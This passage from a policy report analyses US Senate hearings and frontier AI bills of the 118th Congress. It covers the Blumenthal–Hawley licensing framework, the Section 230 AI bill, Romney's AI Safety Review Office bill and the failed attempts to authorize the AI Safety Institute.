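| 2 | Principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) |
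| 3 | Legislation | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
| 4 | Journalism | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
| 5 | Election deepfakes | David Scanlan (New Hampshire's secretary of state), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) |
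| 6 | Insiders' perspectives | Helen Toner (Georgetown University), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (University of California, Berkeley) |

Unlike the Insight Forums, the hearings had no witness from a union or a civil-rights group.

Leach grouped passages of the testimony into themes, looking for ideas that drew on older visions of technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest, and found three. Industry witnesses promised enormous benefits from AI, treated its development as unstoppable, and tied the success of American AI companies to American values. Leach argues that senators took up these ideas, often without the witnesses' caveats, and that this made strong regulation look impossible or even un-American. Her best example is Blumenthal's response to the experts who wanted to pause AI development. "I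 don't think it's going to happen," he said, and compared the situation to a gold rush.

Leach's evidence that these ideas were common is stronger than her evidence of where the senators got them. Blumenthal spoke of AI curing cancer in his opening statement at the first hearing, before any witness had spoken. Leach quotes both Dally and Booker saying that nobody can put the AI genie back in the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Companies could still have influenced the senators earlier, since Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for advising his subcommittee in private.

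The study also depends on one author's judgment. Leach chose the quotations she found representative and doesn't count how often each theme came up, so readers can't tell how much testimony went the other way. Some details are also wrong. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 names. She labels eight of them simply as tech industry, and gets to ten only by including Marcus and Bengio, whom she also labels as academics. Ten of 21 is just under half, not the overwhelming majority she describes.

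Leach also writes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power. He did reject a pause, but Leach does not discuss the licensing framework he published halfway through the hearings. That framework would have taken some power from the companies by requiring them to get a licence before selling their main product.

### The framework's five parts

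The two senators announced the framework on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog run by the law firm Covington. The full text is in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and proposals. The framework's five parts cover licensing, liability, exports, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted the licensing body and private citizens to be able to sue AI companies when their systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm that the law recognizes. They also wanted Congress to make clear that AI isn't covered by Section 230, a 1996 provision that generally protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. And they wanted direct bans on some existing harms, such as sexual deepfakes of real people.

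The framework called for trade controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries guilty of gross human-rights violations. Its transparency rules would have required developers to publish essential information about their models' training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the models. Companies would also have had to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and mark deepfakes as artificial.

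The consumer protections would mostly bind businesses that use AI. A bank that let a model turn down loan applications, for example, would have to tell applicants and let them ask for a human review. People would control how AI systems use their personal data. Generative AI "involving kids" would face strict limits, but the senators didn't say what those limits would be.

### A developer applies

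Suppose a company is building a chatbot on a new model about as capable as GPT-4, and Congress has enacted the framework as Blumenthal and Hawley wrote it.

The framework would have required developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" to register, but its only guidance on which models qualified was the example of GPT-4. It set no threshold for training compute, cost or test performance, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute. The senators also did not say whether a company should register before training or just before release, or whether a firm that adapts someone else's model would have to register. A separate rule would have covered models for "high-risk situations" such as facial recognition, however small the developer.

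The framework would have required companies developing certain AI models to register with a new independent oversight body. The senators wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, to keep the industry from capturing it, and suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law too. They didn't decide who would run the body, whether the president could dismiss its leaders, or how much money it would have.

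To get a licence, a company would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. This was weaker than what Altman had proposed in May, because the company would have had to run tests but the model wouldn't have had to pass any. If testers had found that a model gave real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the company would still have met the testing requirement, and the framework left open whether it could release the model.

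The oversight body could audit a company seeking a licence, but the senators gave no grounds for refusing one, no deadline for a decision and no right of appeal. They also didn't state plainly that a company must not train or release a model without a licence, although a licensing scheme would make little sense without that rule. If the licence covered only release, a company could train a model and use it internally indefinitely without one.

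If the company got its licence and a criminal then used its chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, the company would have to report the incident. The oversight body would include the incident in a public database if it was significant. The framework doesn't define "significant" or set a deadline for reports. It also doesn't mention fines or a power to suspend or revoke a licence, and that power was the feature Graham had cared about most. The hospital might be able to sue, but Congress would still have to decide whether the hospital had to prove that the company had been careless.

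All this assumes that the company keeps the model on its own computers. If it instead published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone could download and run the model. Losing the licence would not affect copies already downloaded, and the company wouldn't hear about most incidents. People in China could also download the weights, so a strict limit on transferring advanced models to China would rule out publishing their weights at all. The framework leaves open whether the senators wanted that.

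A framework can omit details, and at the third hearing, on 12 September, Blumenthal said that neither he nor Hawley had any "pride of ownership" and that they wanted detailed suggestions. But most of these gaps were substantive. A company might support a duty to register but strongly oppose an agency that could block its product's release.

### Was licensing a good idea?

The best reason for licensing is that it works before anyone gets hurt. A lawsuit can compensate a victim and make other companies more careful, but no company could pay for a pandemic its model helped start. A licence also requires the developer to show that its product is safe. Marcus wanted someone to check a product before a company released it to 100 million users.

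Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was open to licensing AI software, and its executive director had told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to do it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework a "strong and positive" step at the third hearing, according to *Oversight of AI* (2023), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

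Support from Microsoft and OpenAI made some people suspicious, because a licence could protect the companies that already had one. A start-up would have to pay for audits and lawyers before it earned anything. Altman's answer, according to GeekWire (2023), was to concentrate oversight on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and he told the senators that new rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source models.

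That is a good answer if the threshold is high enough to exempt small firms. But Blumenthal and Hawley hadn't set one, and their rule for high-risk uses would have covered small facial-recognition firms. Even with a high threshold, the burden would fall first on companies about to catch up with the leaders.

IBM objected that licensing targets the wrong thing. Montgomery wanted "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI and the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. A hiring tool would face tests for bias, for example, while a tool that recommends films would face very few requirements. But Hirono pointed out that the same general-purpose model can write a joke or help with election fraud. A developer can't know in advance which its customers will want. Regulating uses makes sense for hiring or lending, where a business chooses to use AI for a particular purpose, but it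 does little about a user who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon.

It was unclear whether a government agency would have had the expertise to do the job. Durbin doubted that Congress could respond quickly and with enough expertise. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Many of the people who understood frontier models worked for the companies that an agency would license, and strong conflict-of-interest rules would have made them harder to hire.

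Montgomery also worried that creating an agency would delay action on harms that existing regulators could already address. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. The shortage of expertise would be a problem for them too, since they would need to hire the same people as a new agency.

A more serious difficulty was that an agency in 2023 would have had few standards for judging a model. CSET thought Congress needed to define safety, responsibility and harm before anyone could license developers properly, and the experts at Schumer's eighth forum soon agreed that standard ways of assessing risk needed more work. This may be why the senators asked developers to maintain testing programmes rather than pass particular tests. An agency could have started that way and added pass marks as the science improved, but in the first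 years a licence would have shown mainly that a company had the right procedures.

Hartzog, the law professor at the third hearing, criticized this kind of rule, calling audits, assessments and certifications "half-measures" that can give lawmakers the illusion of having done enough. He argued that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist at all, though he didn't think the measures were worthless. An agency with the power to refuse a licence could ask that question, but the framework gave it no clear power to act on the answer.

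Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, doubted that control was possible. He told the senators that AI algorithms were widely available, that anyone could send AI software around the world at the press of a button, and that no country or company controlled a chokepoint. On this view, an American licence would restrain only American companies. Altman, however, had argued in May that the United States could set standards that other countries would have to follow, because training the most powerful models takes advanced chips and few companies make competitive ones.

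Altman was more convincing about new frontier models, which need enormous numbers of chips, while Dally was more convincing about models that are already public. Dally's employer sells those chips and had an obvious interest in denying that they were a chokepoint. If nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes the weights, the government has more reason to examine it before release.

### The bill they did introduce

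In June 2023, three months before the framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) has only two operative clauses. One would remove Section 230's protection from an online service in any civil claim or criminal charge that "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. The other defines generative AI as any system that can produce new text, images, audio or other media from a person's input. The bill would have kept Section 230's protection for services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

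Courts might have reached much the same result for chatbots without a new law. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for other people's words, and Marcus had told the subcommittee that reproducing content is fundamentally different from generating it. Altman said OpenAI wasn't claiming the protection. Hawley and Blumenthal could therefore present the bill as a clarification that would let victims sue without first arguing about Section 230.

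Their opponents thought the bill went much further. On 11 December 2023, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders of both parties that it would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, posted the letter. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) names other signatories, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress.

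The concern about the bill's wording was reasonable. A claim only had to "involve" generative AI, so a social network that used AI to translate a user's post might have lost its protection for what the user wrote. The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* warned that the bill could stop the next digital revolution before it started. That seems exaggerated, because the head of the leading chatbot company had disclaimed the protection, but a narrower bill could have covered chatbots without affecting the translated post.

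On 13 December, a week after the last Insight Forum, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. He said in his speech that it would break up a "cartel" of big government and big tech and let parents go to court (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023). Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked the bill by objecting (Washington Examiner, *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz*, 2023). Cruz complained that there had been too little debate on it, according to Cohen's *Senate Rejects Bill Stripping Section 230 Protections for AI in Landmark Vote* (2023). Despite that headline, the Senate held no roll-call vote, and no other senator had to take a position.

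Cruz had a point about the lack of debate. The bill had gone to the Commerce Committee, where he was the senior Republican, and the tracking service BillTrack50 records no committee action on it after the referral in June. The service lists only Hawley and Blumenthal as sponsors. Neither Graham nor Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, signed on, although at the May hearing Graham had been angry that parents couldn't sue social media companies over the bullying of their children, and Klobuchar had said she shared his view of Section 230.

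Even if the act had passed, it would have done little about frontier AI in particular. It covered every image generator and chatbot regardless of size, and it would have required no testing, registration or reporting.

### Why was there no licensing bill?

Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, Inside Privacy reported at the time. There is no sign that he and Hawley published one before that Congress ended in January 2025. In the next Congress, they introduced a bill on advanced AI in 2025 and pushed for a vote on it in 2026.

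It isn't clear why the senators never turned the framework into a bill, though writing one would certainly have lost them supporters. A licence required only for systems well beyond GPT-4 might have suited Altman, but Hartzog would probably have seen it as another half-measure. A firm power to block releases would have put Microsoft's support at risk. If the bill had restricted the publication of model weights, the senators would have had to fight open-source developers as well. If it hadn't, any developer could have put its model outside the agency's control by publishing the weights.

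They would also have needed time on the Senate floor, which Schumer controlled, and his working group's roadmap didn't even recommend compulsory testing. They also needed a good number of Republicans besides Hawley. Graham had sounded ready to create a new regulator in May 2023, but in December Cruz blocked a bill that had a Republican lead sponsor and involved no regulator or licence.

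## Which frontier AI bills were introduced, and how far did each get?

Members of the 118th Congress wrote more than 120 bills on AI, according to Dowdall's article for the National Association of Counties, *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*. Only a handful would have affected how companies build and release frontier models, and none of the main ones got a floor vote in either chamber. The bill with the best chance of passing would have given the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) a basis in law without requiring anything of companies. The strictest would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of a dangerous model, but its sponsors introduced it two weeks before the Congress ended.

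A bill counts as a frontier AI bill here if it would have given companies that train large general-purpose models a new duty concerning the safety of those models, or set up a federal body, standard or test for such models. This excludes the many bills on deepfakes, election advertising, copyright and the government's own use of AI. It also excludes Hawley and Blumenthal's liability bill, which covered every chatbot and contained no safety duty.

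Five bills matter most. They run here from the lightest burden on developers to the heaviest:

| Bill | Sponsor | Cosponsors | What it would have done | Burden on developers | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Maria Cantwell (D) | 4 R, 3 D, 1 independent | Authorize AISI and support voluntary standards | Voluntary standards | Committee report to the Senate, 18 December 2024 |
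| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) | Jay Obernolte (R) | 8 D, 3 R | Authorize a similar centre under another name | Voluntary standards | Committee approval, 11 September 2024 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 6881) | Don Beyer (D) | 4 D | Have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules | Disclosure | Referral to committee, 22 December 2023 |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | John Thune (R) | 4 D, 3 R | As introduced, require risk assessments and self-certification for certain uses of AI | Testing, but mainly by companies that use AI | Committee report to the Senate with new text, 18 December 2024 |
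| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Mitt Romney (R) | 2 D, 1 R, 1 independent | Require a safety test before release and allow the government to ban a model | Testing, with a government veto | Referral to committee, 19 December 2024 |

### Thune and Klobuchar: regulate the use

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who became majority leader in January 2025, introduced S. 3312 in November 2023 with Amy Klobuchar and six other senators. Akin's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation and Accountability Act* (2023) calls it his "long-awaited AI certification bill". The bill set stricter rules for riskier uses, the approach that IBM's Christina Montgomery had recommended at the Judiciary hearing in May.

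The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* put the heaviest duties on "critical-impact" systems. These were systems that both help make important decisions in critical infrastructure, criminal justice, or the collection of biometric data without consent, and pose a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights.

A security company might use a frontier developer's general-purpose model to build a service that recognizes shoppers by their faces without asking them. If the service counted as critical-impact, the company would have to complete a risk assessment at least 30 days before launch, describing how it tests the system, measures the risks and monitors them over time. It would then have 90 days to send the Commerce Department a report, so the department might not learn of the assessment until two months after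 the launch. The department could not block a launch based on the report.

The Commerce Department would also have written binding testing standards, after publishing a three-year plan and consulting an advisory committee of up to 15 people. Once a standard took effect, the security company would have certified its own compliance. A violation could have cost up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The department could have banned a company from deploying a critical-impact system only if it had broken the rules on purpose.

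A second tier covered "high-impact" systems, built specifically to make decisions about things like jobs, housing and credit. A company using one would have had to send the Commerce Department a report on the system's design and safety plans before deploying it and every year afterwards.

The bill would have required much less of the underlying model's developer. If the developer had agreed to supply the security company, it would have had to give that company an overview of the training data, the model's size and architecture, and its known capabilities and risks. But the civil penalties applied only to businesses deploying AI systems. The enforcement section also protected developers from having to disclose confidential business information, and many developers treat a model's size and architecture as confidential.

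A frontier developer offering its own chatbot to the public would have had even fewer duties. An all-purpose chatbot isn't specifically built for hiring decisions or intended to run a power grid, so the company would mostly have had to tell users that the content was AI-generated. It could have trained a model with ten times the compute that triggered reporting under Executive Order 14110 and released it without any safety testing.

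The bill was also badly suited to rare disasters. It defined a significant risk as a combination of "severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration" risk of harm, so a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophic blackout might not qualify. The provision closest to the concerns about frontier AI would have had NIST study ways to detect and understand "anomalous behavior" in AI systems, but it placed no duty on companies.

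The Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024, after replacing its entire text. Members of both parties could therefore agree on some version of the bill, but they might not have accepted all the original duties.

### Making developers publish information

H.R. 6881 applied more directly to the companies that build foundation models. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to decide what those companies must disclose about their models. According to BillTrack50, the disclosures would have covered training data, data governance, capabilities and limitations, and benchmark performance. The FTC would have consulted other agencies, kept the disclosure standards up to date and enforced them.

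Disclosure is a fairly light duty because a company can comply without changing its model or delaying its release. Disclosure can also support stronger rules later, since regulators need to know what models can do before deciding which to examine, and researchers need company claims to check. But a developer could have accurately disclosed a dangerous weakness and still released the model.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 22 December 2023 and stayed there for the rest of the Congress. LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) lists five sponsors, all Democrats, so the bill had no Republican sponsor to argue for it on a committee that Republicans controlled.

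Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that members of both parties introduced a new AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in March 2026. By then California, New York and Colorado had their own rules, and companies were asking for one federal standard. Companies had much less to gain from a federal disclosure law in 2023.

### Romney's office for reviewing models

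In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published a framework for dealing with extreme risks from AI. They proposed requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, with terms that depended on how dangerous the model was. They left open whether a new agency or an existing one would issue the licences.

Romney, Reed, Moran and King turned their framework into a detailed bill, which Blumenthal and Hawley did not do with theirs. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined them. A press release from her office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, says they based the bill, S. 5616, on the framework. The bill dropped the licence but kept the government's power to stop a model's release.

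The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* defines a covered model as one that was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, is accessible to users in the United States, and is either general-purpose or designed for subjects such as biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. Every two years the Commerce Secretary would have recommended changes to the definition based on what models could do, but Congress would have had to pass another law to adopt them.

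A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience, would have enforced the rules. To help address the worry that government lacked the expertise for this work, the senators would have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules on appointments and pay. They would also have had eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, each lend it at least one employee.

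It would have worked as follows for a company that had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wanted to sell access to it.

1. While developing the model, the company follows the office's standards for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. It also follows security standards for protecting the model's weights from theft.
2. Before release, it runs an evaluation that the office has designed. FedScoop calls this a "take-home test", because the company does the testing itself. The test measures whether the model makes chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats worse than they would be without it.
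3. The company sends the office its results and a written notice that it plans to release the model.
4. The office may review the model, and if it does, it has 90 days to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. It can ask the company for more material.
5. If the office finds that the remaining risk to national security is too high, it can prohibit the release. It has to explain why. The company can then fix the model and ask for another review, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

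Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. A company that broke any of the bill's other rules could have been fined up to $1 million a day.

This was much stricter than the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, but also narrower. The office could not require a company to test for discrimination, job losses or most of the ways people might lose control of an AI system. Malo Bourgon and Stuart Russell had worried about loss of control at the eighth Insight Forum. The bill didn't mention an AI system escaping onto outside computers, though that might have counted as a cyber risk.

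The test's central comparison would have been hard to make. The office would have had to estimate how well "a person" could create a threat without a covered model, and that baseline would be very different for a novice than for a trained virologist. A model that is useless to the virologist could greatly help the novice. The person could also use AI models below the threshold, so as those improved, the baseline would rise and a new frontier model would look less dangerous.

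The bill also didn't plainly require the company to wait during the 90-day review. The Commerce Secretary could have set a waiting period by regulation, but without one a company could have published its model's weights the day after giving notice. The definition of a covered model was awkward too, because users can't normally access a model still in training. The senators clearly meant to cover training, because they defined a developer to include anyone taking steps to start a training run. The ban applied only to giving people outside the company access, so a developer could have kept using a banned model internally.

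Cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips would also have had to collect the names and locations of foreign customers and identify suspicious transactions. Owners of very large data centres would have had to report the centres' locations. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of 320,000 of the Nvidia A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's example. A data centre of that size could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

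The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, welcomed the bill in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* as the first federal bill with "robust oversight" of frontier AI. That seems fair, since it was the only one of the five bills with a compute threshold, a required test and a regulator able to act on the result.

Romney and his fellow sponsors introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before the Congress ended on 3 January, so it had no realistic chance of getting a hearing, let alone becoming law. Romney was retiring and couldn't reintroduce it himself, but another senator could use the text as a starting point. It's unclear why the bill took so long. It cites a September 2023 Senate hearing at which witnesses warned that the government might lack the authority to deal with the risks the bill addresses,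 and the framework came out in April 2024, when the committees still had eight months left.

### Commissions, testing and exports

Several lighter bills would have ordered studies of AI or controlled particular dangers. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, proposed a commission to recommend how the government should regulate AI (H.R. 4223). Senators Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, proposed that the health department assess whether AI could help someone develop a biological weapon (S. 2399). Neither bill would have required anything of developers. Markey and Lieu also led bills to ensure that humans make any decision to launch nuclear weapons, but those would have restricted the armed forces rather than AI companies.

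Two other bills dealt with testing. The VET AI Act (S. 4769), from John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside audits of AI systems. Axios reported that it cleared the Commerce Committee but was unlikely to go further in 2024, even though Hickenlooper's office had made small changes to meet objections. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, sponsored the TEST AI Act (S. 3162), which would have set up government facilities for testing AI systems. Hickenlooper's and Luján's offices both promised to try again in the next Congress.

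The ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) would have given the government clearer authority to control exports of AI systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it overwhelmingly in May 2024. It could have seriously burdened some developers, especially those who publish their models' weights. But its supporters could present it as a way to keep American technology from China, an easier argument to make to Republicans than one for a domestic regulator.

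### Giving AISI a law of its own

The Commerce Department had set up AISI without a statute, so a new administration could close it or change its role without Congress's approval. S. 4178 would have authorized the institute within NIST. The bill's sponsor, Maria Cantwell of Washington, chaired the Commerce Committee, and her cosponsors included Schumer and the two Republicans in his working group, Young and Rounds. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) also lists as cosponsors Hickenlooper, Luján, Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, and Kyrsten Sinema, an independent.

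The bill covered testing facilities and international cooperation as well as AISI. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024*, describes the standards, metrics and evaluation tools as "voluntary" in a heading, so a developer could have ignored those standards without breaking the law.

The House version, H.R. 9497, came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lieu, who together led the House's AI task force. It would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, with much the same purpose but without "safety" in the name. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), the bill authorized $10 million. That is less than a three-thousandth of the $32 billion a year that Schumer's working group wanted for AI innovation, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the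 money. According to Modern Action, a site that summarizes bills, companies would not have had to share private data with the centre, and it would have closed after six years unless Congress extended it.

The two bills differed little. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) notes that the House bill gave the job of setting up the centre to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology. The revised Senate bill gave it to "the Director" without saying of what, an omission negotiators could easily have fixed. That presumably meant the director of NIST, who is also the under secretary, but another part of the Senate bill used "Director" for the head of the National Science Foundation.

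Companies also wanted the bill. On 29 July 2024, two days before the Senate markup, more than 45 organizations asked Congress in a letter to authorize AISI, according to *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024). Gastfriend's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), organized the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association.

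They sent another letter on 21 October, to the leaders of both parties in both chambers (ITI and ARI 2024). It had 66 signatories, including ITI and ARI themselves, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, which had opposed licensing. The signatories agreed that the government should know how to test AI, though some disagreed about whether it could cause extinction. They included both the think tank that Hodan Omaar represented at the doomsday forum, which signed through its Center for Data Innovation, and the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded.

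The letter's signatories asked for a law before the end of the Congress, with money for research and for testing models before release. They argued that other countries were setting up their own institutes and that the United States risked letting them write the rules. They also said a law would give NIST's role "much needed certainty". The bill offered companies a stable government body to work with and imposed no new obligations, so signing was easy. Signing is therefore weak evidence of whether Meta or OpenAI would have accepted compulsory testing.

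### What went wrong?

Ted Cruz was the main opponent of S. 4178. At the July markup he offered an amendment that would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order, the White House's earlier AI Bill of Rights, or anything similar. According to Axios, no other senator supported it. The Senate committee approved S. 4178. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9497 by voice vote on 11 September, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*.

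Young said that nobody had offered a "substantive objection" to the bill, and that he was happy to rename the institute. He was right that the institute's standards were voluntary, but Cruz's suspicion had some basis, because a government that knows how to test models can much more easily make the tests compulsory later. Romney's bill would have had AISI offer technical help to companies facing a possible ban. Stopping the institute early made sense for someone who opposed that kind of regulation altogether.

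Still, blocking the bill did not remove AISI while Biden was president. Congress could have limited the institute's work by statute, and lawmakers who feared it would become a regulator could have required its standards to stay voluntary. After Trump won the election, Cruz could simply wait a few weeks for a president who had promised to repeal Biden's order.

Supporters had hoped to attach AI measures to a bill that Congress had to pass. Dowdall names the two options, the NDAA and a government funding deal, and says both Speaker Johnson and Schumer had indicated that they would try. After the election, lawmakers in both parties were still optimistic about AISI, and NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* found Republicans the most optimistic. Some of the AISI bill's strongest supporters were Republicans.

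By the first week of December, the talks had collapsed. Dowdall reports that key lawmakers preferred to negotiate again under the new Congress and president. The House and Senate armed services committees released the final NDAA on 7 December. K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) reports that the NDAA was expected to be the last chance to pass AI bills, but negotiators left many of them out. The NDAA didn't authorize AISI, according to *Tech Weekly* (2024), a newsletter from the lobbying firm Franklin Square Group, although it did include an AI security centre at the National Security Agency. The year-end funding bill didn't authorize AISI either.

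On 18 December, eleven days after the NDAA text came out, Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 and S. 3312 to the Senate. This put them on the Senate's calendar, 140 days after her committee approved them. The Congressional Budget Office sent its cost estimate for the House bill the same day. By then Congress had no time left to pass any of these bills.

After the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, House members took up the idea again in 2026 with a bill to authorize the center under its new name. The bill's text, on BillSponsor, uses the same section number that H.R. 9497 had proposed.

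### Did the lighter bills get further?

The burden a bill placed on developers only partly explains how far it got. The bills to authorize AISI, which relied on voluntary standards, got through committee in both chambers, while Romney's bill never had a markup, though it was introduced too late for a fair comparison. H.R. 6881 would have required developers to publish information, which is easier than the testing and certification in S. 3312, yet it stalled while S. 3312 reached the Senate calendar on the same day as S. 4178. The proposal for a commission, which would have placed no burden on developers, never got out of committee.

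Sponsorship better matches how far the bills got. Each of the three main bills that cleared a committee had sponsors from both parties. Cantwell chaired the committee that handled her bill, and all eight sponsors of S. 3312 sat on it. By contrast, H.R. 6881 had only Democratic sponsors in a Republican-controlled House.

There are too few bills to separate the effect of a bill's regulatory burden on its progress from the effect of its sponsorship. A senator who wants Republican cosponsors may weaken a bill before introducing it, and the Commerce Committee rewrote S. 3312 before approving it. Lawmakers may also drop the most burdensome proposals before they become bills. Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced their licensing scheme, and Romney's group replaced its licence with a veto, so a comparison of introduced bills leaves out both licensing proposals.

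The cosponsor lists suggest that a coalition for frontier AI legislation would also have been hard to build. Nineteen senators sponsored at least one of the three main Senate bills. Nine of them were Republicans, exactly the number a united Democratic caucus needed to end a filibuster, but most of the nine had backed only bills that required very little of the companies building the models. Wicker was the only Republican on more than one of the bills, and nobody who sponsored Romney's had sponsored either of the others.

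## What did Congress enact, and was so little unusual?

In 2023 and 2024 Congress enacted a handful of laws that mention AI, but none imposed a safety duty on private developers of frontier models. Few of the hundreds of AI bills passed, but Congress passes fewer than one bill in fifty overall. Bills on children's online safety and data privacy had much clearer majority support and also failed. The lack of a frontier AI safety law is therefore weak evidence on its own that few legislators wanted one.

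### How many AI bills were there?

The largest count of AI bills comes from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* found 181 AI bills in Congress in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, and only one that passed. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* lowered the 2023 figure to 171 and counted 221 bills and four new laws for 2024. That makes 392 bills and about five laws for the 118th Congress, so about 1.3% of the bills became law.

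The National Association of Counties, by contrast, counted a little over 120 AI bills in the same Congress. Such gaps arise mainly because each group defines an AI bill differently. Stanford HAI searches for the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it picks up bills that mention AI only in passing. Its data include a spending act for 2019 that encouraged agencies to consider training workers in fields such as cybersecurity, energy and AI. The law firm Mintz, in its tracker *AI Legislation*, tried to include only bills that were primarily about regulating AI or would have created significant AI rules or programmes. George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics (IDDP) tracked only proposals relevant to generative AI.

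The number of bills also depends on when they were counted, since more were introduced every month. TRP's *Federal Activity Tracker* (2024), a memo dated 11 January, lists just 17 House bills. Many proposals also have House and Senate versions, which count as two bills although Congress needs to pass only one.

No single count follows AI bills through every stage, so the figures below come from different lists and give only a rough picture.

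| Stage in the 118th Congress | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 392 | Bills in Stanford HAI's count |
| Approved by a House committee | At least 10 | Bills with AI in the title |
| Passed by one chamber only | At least 2 | Senate bills on sexual deepfakes |
| Enacted | About 5 | Laws in Stanford HAI's count |

The committee figure comes from Legilist, a bill-tracking site that gives the last action on each bill. None of the ten bills got a vote on the House floor. Nine cleared their committee in September 2024, and the committee vote is the last action listed for each. The tenth, a bill on the government's own use of AI, reached the House calendar on 18 December. The ENFORCE Act on exports, which doesn't have AI in its title, got the strongest recorded vote of any bill closely related to frontier AI, 43 to 3 in the Foreign Affairs Committee, but it also went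 no further.

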